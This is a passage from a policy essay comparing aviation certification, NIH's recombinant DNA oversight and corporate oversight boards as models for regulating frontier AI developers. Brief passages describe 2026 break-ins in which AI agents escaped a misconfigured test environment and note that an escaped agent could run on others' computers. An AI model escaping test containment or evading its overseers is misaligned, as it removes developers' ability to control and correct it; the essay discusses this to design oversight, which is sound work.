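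The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. They also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and concealed MCAS from pilots. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

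Other investigators had already reached some of the same conclusions. In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Indonesia's accident investigators criticised Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and its assumptions about how pilots would respond.

None of these investigations traced the crashes to a coding mistake in MCAS, which appears to have done what its detailed specifications called for. But the standard's safeguards failed on a related feature, a warning that Boeing intended every MAX to give pilots when its two sensors disagreed. The software showed the warning only on planes with an optional display. Boeing found the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and didn't tell the FAA until after the first crash. Boeing maintained that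 pilots didn't need the warning to fly safely.

The bigger failure was in the requirements. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. DO-178C starts from that kind of rating, so if engineers underestimate the danger, a team can meet every objective for the assigned level and still build something unsafe.

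Delegation then made the mistake harder to catch, because FAA staff had too little information and involvement to question Boeing's assumptions. Closer oversight might not have prevented the crashes. The assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so its engineers might have accepted them anyway, just as inspectors at Davis-Besse shared the industry's mistaken belief about boric acid. But with closer oversight, the FAA's engineers would have had a better chance of noticing how much depended on one sensor.

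Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff thought this made matters worse, because two crashes of a compliant aircraft in five months showed that the regulations themselves were flawed.

### What outside experts found at Boeing

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and of the work the FAA had delegated to the company. The law specified what kinds of experts should sit on the panel, and the FAA chose the members. They included two NASA specialists but also several FAA employees, one of whom managed the office that oversaw Boeing.

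The panel had far more access than most outside reviewers get. Over a year, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people ranging from line workers to a board member. But its members had to sign non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, which prevented them from using assistants or publishing proprietary information. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

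The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had set up a confidential reporting portal, but employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Those reports did not always reach the company's safety system, and managers could end up investigating complaints from their own chain of command.

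Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to protect the unit's members from pressure, and the panel agreed that this helped. But the company could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A member's ordinary supervisor could also take part in the annual review of her work for the FAA. When the panel asked for measurements showing whether Boeing's reforms were working, the company provided none. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022.

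Independence was also at risk within the FAA. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the agency's own oversight team and Boeing's delegated staff, without consulting either. Protecting inspectors from their employer does little good if the company can get the regulator's managers to overrule them. FAA staff had also asked Boeing's delegated employees for information outside their official role, which put those employees in an awkward position between Boeing and the FAA.

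The panel could only make recommendations. It made 53 and asked Boeing for an action plan within six months. The FAA agreed with all 53, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and began tracking their completion. Most of the panel's evidence came from interviews and surveys, so it could not measure how often retaliation happened. But the evidence showed that, five years after the second crash, some of the employees certifying aircraft on the government's behalf still feared retaliation for objecting.

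### Amodei's proposal for an FAA for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that the United States regulate the most capable AI models much as it regulates aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency would do the testing, or the government would authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. The government could block or reverse a release if a model posed unacceptable risks.

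Anthropic's more detailed Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply the rules to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Evaluators would get the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its best models, and would publish their own review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Industry-wide funding could pay for their work. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

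According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal is stricter than OpenAI's plan from eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has instead proposed an industry-funded regulator modelled on those in finance. Anthropic would have to follow the rules it proposed, but it could afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival that had just crossed the spending threshold.

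However, the power to block could be much weaker than the FAA's. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA is satisfied, so the manufacturer has to make the case for safety. Under one of the options Anthropic offers legislators, the agency would have to sue to impose any remedy. It might also be allowed to act only on listed violations, including an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of the risk. A developer could then release a model unless someone stopped it in time.

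The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator needs more than the power to block a product. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane in 2017, but it didn't understand the system that would cause the crashes. AI evaluators would need to know what questions to ask, and the right to ask "relevant questions" under Anthropic's plan would help only if the company answered candidly.

Amodei's proposal borrows more from the FAA's control over release than from its control over development. The main exception is security, where Anthropic would require a programme covering the whole development environment. Risk reports would also cover internal models substantially riskier than the public ones, but the remedies focus on deployment. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even for a test flight.

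*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, moved closer to oversight of development. It proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These ideas have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of that month, but Stanton thought this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

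### Requirements for a trained model

DO-178C works only if people can write down what the software should do. Hayhurst and colleagues describe requirements as a finite list of verifiable behaviours and features. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, and engineers usually can't trace a behaviour to a line of code or a deliberate choice.

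MC/DC would be almost useless here because the program that runs a model mostly multiplies numbers and contains few decisions of the "(A and B) or C" kind. Testers could exercise all of them without learning whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The levels would also be hard to apply, because they depend on what the software is for, and the same model might write a birthday poem and then edit a power station's code.

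Developers can still write high-level requirements, such as that a model must not substantially help anyone build a biological weapon. But they can't break these down into detailed requirements and check the code against each one. They can run tests, but they have no detailed requirements to show that the tests cover enough. Boeing had a similar problem with a requirement that MCAS should not interact objectionably with the pilots' flying, which gives a tester little idea of which situations to try.

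Aviation's standard-setters have recognised that machine learning needs separate treatment. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering society, formed a joint group to develop standards for using machine learning in aircraft.

The aviation method fits the ordinary software around a model much better. A company could require in writing that an agent under test have no route to the internet, trace that requirement to particular network settings, and test them before every run. An independent colleague could then check the result. Anthropic mostly blamed its 2026 break-ins on a misconfigured test environment, a kind of mistake this method is good at catching. The method would offer less protection against a model that looks for a way out, because engineers can only test the routes they have thought of.

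Outside experts could also set standards for the development process without specifying every behaviour. They could require a developer to record the data and rewards it used, track each version of a model, investigate unexpected results and have someone outside the team check that it followed its plan. These rules wouldn't prove a model safe, but they would give investigators much better records.

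The committee would need to work much faster than its aviation counterpart. RTCA published one edition of its standard in 1992 and the next, DO-178C, 19 years later. The FAA took another 19 months to recognise DO-178C. Rules for recording and checking work might last that long, but AI developers would need new tests for dangerous capabilities every few months.

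## Genetic engineering: a panel that approved experiments in advance

In the late 1970s, American safety rules for genetic engineering changed about every three months, much faster than aviation's. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued them on the advice of an outside panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Scientists needed approval before starting the riskiest experiments, so NIH could prevent dangerous work instead of investigating it afterwards. But the rules bound only institutions that took NIH money for this research, which left out most private companies.

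Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. They typically insert a gene from another species into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides and may make a useful protein from it, such as human insulin. Some scientists worried that a harmless bacterium might acquire a gene from a cancer virus or a gene for a toxin, and then escape from the laboratory.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

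In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor urged Berg to stop the experiment, and Mertz gave it up, as the historian Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Two years later, another of Berg's students helped show that bacteria could copy animal genes, which made many more experiments possible.

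In a letter published in July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance new to their species. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. The biologists also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

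The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people from 15 countries attended, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by Talbot, an NIH official. They recommended resuming most experiments, with precautions that matched the risk. RAC met for the first time the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued its guidelines 16 months later. NIH (1976) pointed out that the guidelines were stricter than the meeting's recommendations.

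### Containment levels and approvals

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also specified biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. For example, scientists could make a strain that was sensitive to sunlight and needed nutrients scarce in nature.

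At first, every permitted experiment had to go through both a local biosafety committee and an NIH office before it could begin. By early 1981 the system was much lighter, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a report for Congress:

| Type of experiment | Approval needed before starting |
|---|---|
| Exempt | None |
| Permitted, at the lowest containment levels (about 85% of permitted experiments) | Usually none, though the local committee reviewed the work |
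| Permitted, at higher levels | Local committee |
| New kinds of experiment or host organism, or more than 10 litres of culture | NIH, advised by RAC |
| Prohibited, such as adding toxin genes or releasing organisms outdoors | An exception from NIH, advised by RAC |

RAC could only advise, and NIH's director made the final decision. But a scientist who needed NIH's approval couldn't begin without it, so the committee's advice had a lot of influence. In one case, an applicant failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a powerful nerve poison. A RAC member happened to know the species and told the others, and they turned the application down.

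Each local committee had at least five members. At least two members, and at least a fifth of the committee, had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members couldn't review their own projects, and anyone could ask to see the minutes. If an institution broke the rules, NIH could cut off funding for the project or for all the institution's projects.

NIH relied heavily on scientists to report their own mistakes. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the team kept working with the resulting bacteria after learning of the breach, though it eventually destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. By 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health, but it couldn't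 tell whether it knew of so few because scientists were obeying the rules or because NIH was missing violations.

### Companies that volunteered

In 1977, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. New York, Maryland and several towns made the guidelines mandatory, but no national law did. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says, apparently mistakenly, that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a government document from the period, explained that no statute gave the government this power. Instead, it described offering companies faster handling of their patent applications if they certified that they followed the guidelines.

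NIH formally added a voluntary scheme for companies in January 1980. They could register their experiments and have NIH check the membership of their biosafety committees. Fifty-one companies had registered committees by 1983. Companies also asked for permission to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria, which they would need to do to sell a product. NIH approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon this way.

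A company that wanted to scale up had to decide what to reveal, because the public could request NIH's records under American freedom-of-information law. The law exempted trade secrets, but in a 1977 memorandum, Whale warned that premature disclosure would essentially eliminate a company's chance of a patent. The scheme therefore let a company show its papers to a government information officer before filing them, and the company got them back if the officer thought the law would require their release. RAC then discussed the application in private. NIH, not the company, decided whether the DNA was well enough understood and free of harmful sequences. The company needed another approval each time it increased the scale, which many in the industry considered unnecessary.

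Companies took part to avoid legislation, and because they knew that a court would probably use the guidelines to judge negligence if someone sued them after an accident. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that newer companies, which hadn't been through the period when a law seemed inevitable, would be more tempted to take shortcuts.

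It also found serious weaknesses in the scheme. A company could withhold important information as a trade secret even if the government disagreed. Some RAC members objected to closed meetings and stayed away, so the committee lost their expertise. RAC began reviewing industrial plans in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. From September 1980, applicants no longer had to describe their containment equipment, and the company's own committee judged whether the plant met the standard. NIH couldn't punish a company that broke the rules.

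Patricia King, a lawyer on RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to be approving projects without any authority over them. In May 1979, RAC had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make the guidelines mandatory for everyone, but the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH kept the scheme voluntary. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies had disobeyed, which is only mildly reassuring because NIH did little to check.

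The guidelines also influenced how Genentech, a start-up, made insulin. Its early work took place in a university laboratory, where the rules required P4 containment for copying the natural human gene. Genentech instead paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which avoided the restriction. The rule existed because natural DNA might carry unknown and harmful fragments, so using an artificial gene served the rule's purpose by largely removing that hazard.

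### Loosening the rules

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered many containment levels in December 1978 and exempted some experiments. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). NIH also funded experiments to measure the risks directly.

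Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before RAC discussed it at an open meeting, and later published its decision. NIH could approve the change only if it found "no significant risk to health or the environment", so the burden of proof was on those who wanted looser rules.

By 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant bacteria and other organisms without any demonstrated harm. The early precautions may have helped prevent harm, but most experiments had been running at the lowest containment levels for several years. Scientists had probably overestimated the danger in 1974. Their caution held back some research, though there is little evidence of how much. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that two European groups gained about a year's head start on copying the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited it.

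Yi cites growing political support for deregulation and private ownership of biotechnology, as well as the evidence, as reasons the rules were loosened. NIH also loosened its monitoring along with the safety requirements. In November 1980 it abolished the document institutions had used to report their riskier experiments, and so lost most of its ability to check how local committees were applying the rules.

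### Gene therapy and the end of case-by-case review

As laboratory work came to seem safe, RAC began reviewing experiments that put DNA into human patients. A working group recommended this role in 1983, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, and the committee reviewed its first plan for such an experiment in 1989.

Researchers also needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a regulator with legal authority, to test a treatment on people, so RAC's review partly duplicated the FDA's. In 1995 NIH and the FDA agreed to decide jointly which trials needed RAC's attention, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. NIH later left formal approval to the FDA. A patient's death in a 1999 trial led to closer scrutiny, but the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, eventually recommended reserving RAC's review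 for truly novel trials. NIH adopted that approach in 2016. In 2019 it ended RAC's case-by-case review and made the committee a general adviser on new biotechnology.

It made sense for the RAC to stop reviewing each trial once the field was less novel and the FDA could handle the reviews. But the RAC had discussed trials in public, while the FDA reviews applications largely in confidence, so the public lost a way to follow the arguments.

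### What the scientists left off the agenda

Many accounts praise the biologists for pausing their own work and helping to create rules that could change with the evidence. Critics say the scientists defined the problem too narrowly and kept other people out. At Asilomar's opening session, the biologist David Baltimore excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from discussion. The organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control the research, but they didn't invite him.

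Some participants also had undisclosed commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. Berg knew about the application while he was preparing the conference, but most of the field did not. NIH also had a conflict of interest, since its main job was to promote the research it was now restricting.

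RAC's first 14 members were all scientists. None was an expert in epidemiology, infectious disease or occupational health, although the main fear was that laboratory workers would catch something and spread it. NIH added two lay members in 1976. In 1978 the government expanded the committee to 25, at least six of them from fields such as law, public policy and public health. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had doubts about adding more lay members but later supported the change because it eased political tensions.

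The experience of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that the scientists had less to fear from public involvement than they thought. In 1976 the city council halted the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a citizens' board to study them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and Talbot writes that none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

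The critics are right that the scientists decided too much among themselves. But the record also supports the claim that experts can tighten rules under uncertainty and loosen them later. Keeping to laboratory safety helped because it gave RAC questions that experiments could answer. It also left no one responsible for the broader questions about how people should use the technology.

### What AI companies could borrow

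NIH's power came from its grants, but frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers. A government could make outside approval a condition of its contracts, but a company could give up the contracts. The voluntary scheme is the more relevant precedent for AI, and it depended on precautions that cost companies little and a believable threat of legislation. Holding back a new model for several weeks could cost an AI company far more than following the guidelines cost a drug company. Legal liability may carry over better, since a court could compare a developer's precautions with those recommended by a respected expert body. But the experts would need legal authority to block a model against a company's wishes.

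RAC's way of dividing the work would be easier to copy. It set rules for common experiments in advance and reviewed unfamiliar ones itself. An AI panel could do the same, leaving routine training and testing to company committees that include outsiders. It would need a clear trigger for its own review, like the 10-litre limit. This could be the amount of computing power used in training, or a plan to give a new model access to the company's own systems. RAC met only four times a year, so an AI panel would probably need full-time staff who could answer within days.

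Advance review might also have helped with the break-ins of 2026. Before a test of hacking ability, an outside reviewer could have asked how the developer knew that the agent had no route to the internet. But the RAC member who spotted the nerve poison knew something that wasn't in the application. Reviewers of AI tests would need similar knowledge, and enough access to check the company's answers.

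Containment is harder to copy for AI. Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it would probably die outside the laboratory, but an AI agent that escapes a test environment can work just as well on someone else's computers. Biologists also used the K-12 strain for years, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next. AI developers release more capable models every few months, and a good record with one model is weaker evidence about its successor. A panel could still relax its rules for older models as experience grew, and start again with stricter ones for each big advance.

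## Oversight panels created by technology companies

The committee that reviewed genetic experiments had influence because NIH controlled research grants. Several technology companies have set up expert panels of their own, without waiting for a government to do it. Such a panel can start work quickly and may see things that other outsiders can't, but the company may be able to ignore it or shut it down. Six panels differ widely in how hard that would be:

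| Panel | Who chooses the members | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council | Google | Advice |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Advice |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The Board itself, though Meta chose many of the first members | Ordering Meta to remove or restore a post |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board, from among its directors | Stopping a release |
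| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, though Anthropic chose the first ones | Electing and removing company directors |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's panel on artificial general intelligence | Not announced | Verifying OpenAI's claim to have built it |

### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It picked eight members and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

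The council collapsed because of a dispute over its members, so nobody learned whether Google would have taken its advice. Google might have avoided the dispute if a separate committee had chosen the first members and taken time to find out how employees would view them.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted long enough to influence the company. Axon appointed the members and paid each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The board met officially twice a year, with other contact in between. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research for the board and drafted its reports. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras.

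In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools. It had not consulted its AI ethics board about using them there, and most of the board's members had recently voted against a much smaller trial with police. Nine of the 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

The members affected that decision only by resigning and publicly explaining why, which they could not do again. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition, the feature the board had advised against six years earlier.

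### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), announced plans for an oversight board in 2018. By then, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users, and critics had blamed Facebook for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026), a discussion with legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Kate Klonick, Board member Kenji Yoshino said the Board was created "out of utter crisis".

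The Oversight Board (2026) reported that it had 20 members in July 2026. Its members select a few cases from users' appeals and questions that Meta refers to them. For each post, they ask whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law.

Meta took unusual care to make the Oversight Board independent. It pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the members. According to the Board, Meta appointed the trustees but can't take its money back, and the trust can spend the money only on the Board. Members serve three-year terms, which the Board can renew twice. Meta can't fire them, and its current and former employees can't join, according to Meta's *oversight board facts*. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now does its own recruiting, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on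 Companies and Governments Alone*, a 2026 Just Security essay by a founding member.

Meta's Oversight Board sees much less of the company than an inspector would. Yoshino described its view as a "keyhole", though one that nobody else outside Meta has. The Board decides only a tiny fraction of the cases people send it, and a decision can take months, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (2026).

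### Binding rulings and non-binding advice

Meta has promised to follow the Board's decisions on whether a post should stay up or come down. The Board has issued more than 200 such decisions, and Yoshino said that Meta has followed all of them.

The most difficult test came in 2023, when the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Board members feared that Hun Sen would retaliate by blocking Facebook in Cambodia, but Meta removed the video as ordered. The Board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but this recommendation was not binding, and Meta rejected it.

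Even the Board's rulings are less binding than they sound. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one". Meta has a contract to follow them, but courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay compensation, not do what it promised. It is hard to see what compensation the Board could claim if Meta left up a post it had been told to remove. Meta has obeyed anyway, presumably because open defiance would destroy the Board's credibility and embarrass the company. Obeying has often been easy, however, because many of the rulings, according to Yoshino, corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would have fixed if anyone there had looked properly.

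He believes the Board has achieved more through its policy recommendations, which are meant to prevent such mistakes from recurring. For example, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the Board considered an altered video of Joe Biden. Meta must respond to each recommendation within 60 days but doesn't have to accept it, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The Board has made over 300 recommendations and says Meta has adopted about 75% of them, wholly or in part.

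That is a respectable record for a body that can only make recommendations. But the Board calculates the figure itself, counts partial changes as adoption, and gives minor clarifications the same weight as major reforms. The figure also leaves out decisions that Meta never brought to the Board.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech without first asking its Oversight Board. The Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed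 and began reviewing the new hate speech policy. Resigning would have been a stronger protest, but they could not have used the threat again, as Axon's board found.

### What irrevocable funding protects

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for the next three years, according to Reuters. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut its funding significantly and told members it might stop paying after 2028, and that staff were expecting layoffs.

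In May the Oversight Board announced an extra $13 million from Meta. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza said in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the Board's work through 2028. The amount is less than half of what Meta had been committing each year.

Because an irrevocable trust funds the Oversight Board, Meta can't take back money it has already paid if it hates a ruling. But it can decline to pay more, and members who hope to keep the Board alive have a reason to worry about that. Irrevocable funding therefore gives a panel a few secure years, unless the company provides a permanent endowment. To spend $30 million a year indefinitely, the Board would need an endowment of about $750 million, assuming it could safely spend 4% of the fund each year. A large AI company could afford that, but it would permanently give up its financial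 influence over the panel.

Other companies could also share the cost, as the Board originally hoped. Klonick said TikTok and several other platforms considered creating similar boards but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino said companies didn't want to join a body they associated with Meta, partly because they worried about confidentiality. They could read the Board's published decisions for free. He now thinks several companies should have funded it from the start. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reported that the Board had taken formal steps towards working with other companies, but that Meta had so far declined to move forward.

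### OpenAI's committee of directors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model over safety concerns, a much more consequential power than the Oversight Board has. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised it as an oversight committee of its board of directors and described it as independent. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were a technology entrepreneur, a lawyer and a retired general. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all four members were OpenAI directors.

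A director has a legal duty to act in the company's interest, while a member of an outside panel owes the company only what the contract requires. If a delay would protect the public but make the company lose its lead, a panel member can recommend it, but a director has to justify it as good for the company or as part of its legal mission. The conflict is milder at OpenAI and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

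Directors also have advantages over outsiders. They can demand internal records, question executives and vote to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's committee gets regular briefings on models in development, so it could in principle object well before release. The White House's agreement with AI companies also provides for board committees.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its Safety and Security Committee would remain under its nonprofit parent. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the company it controls, which gives him some distance from the business. OpenAI would also find it harder to abolish the committee quietly because it made these promises to state law enforcement.

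The public still can't see what the committee does. Just Security's essay points out that its decisions are secret, and that OpenAI added mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee had good reasons to allow this or never considered it.

### Anthropic's trust and the power to choose directors

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. That number has grown over time, and *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the trust had appointed a majority of the board by July 2026. A court can enforce shareholders' voting rights more directly than a contract like Meta's, so Anthropic would find it harder to ignore the trust than Meta would to ignore its Oversight Board.

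Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls who runs the company but doesn't make each decision about training or safety. Apart from its new role in outside reviews of Risk Reports, it has to work through the directors. The trust was already in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The trustees may have thought the change sensible, but they publish so little that it's hard to know how closely they examined it.

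Yoshino and Lemos, who are both on the Oversight Board, call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "genuinely innovative" but object to its secrecy, since its governing agreement was not public when they wrote. Trustees served one-year terms, which could make those who wanted to stay more cautious about upsetting the company, though the trustees themselves choose who fills the seats. Shareholders could also override the trust. Anthropic has said that this would take a large supermajority, so the trust's strength depends on the size of that supermajority and who holds the shares.

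Even an undisputed legal power can fail if the company's employees and investors rebel. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. The board's only public explanation was vague, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. A detailed, published decision of the kind the Oversight Board writes might have won them more support, although many employees also had a lot of money at stake.

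### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under its early agreements with Microsoft, its largest corporate backer, OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the technology from that point on.

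In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't say who would choose or pay the experts, or what they could examine.

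This arrangement dealt with the main objection by giving the two companies opposing interests. OpenAI would gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so if either tried to ignore the panel, the other would have good reason to enforce the contract. An AI safety panel could gain similar protection if an insurer or a government customer relied on its findings. But the two sides can still agree to drop a panel. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that the revenue payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed much of the panel's purpose.

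The panel also had no role in safety. It could have confirmed that OpenAI had built an extraordinarily capable system without asking how the company trained it or whether anyone could control it.

### What Oversight Board members propose for AI

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board now recommend similar panels for AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos want panels with irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause. Each panel would publish its reasoning and have a duty to act within a defined remit. Some of its decisions would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

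The founding member's essay in Just Security proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no panel depends on a single company, and recommends that panels choose their own members from open nominations. It also calls for fewer lawyers and more engineers, behavioural scientists and public health specialists. Panels would have a mandate to look for risks before they cause harm, since waiting for individual cases would be too slow for AI.

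In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel criticises the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. She writes that the document gives users no rights and no way to appeal, and that nobody outside the company reviews how well the model follows it. She wants users to get an explanation when a decision materially affects them, and a way to challenge harmful answers or unexplained refusals. These protections would be useful to customers, but they concern the finished product and would do little about a model that only the company's engineers can use.

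In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience at Meta to assess what independent oversight of frontier AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A company that creates a panel with real power similarly gives up in advance some decisions that it may later be tempted to get wrong.

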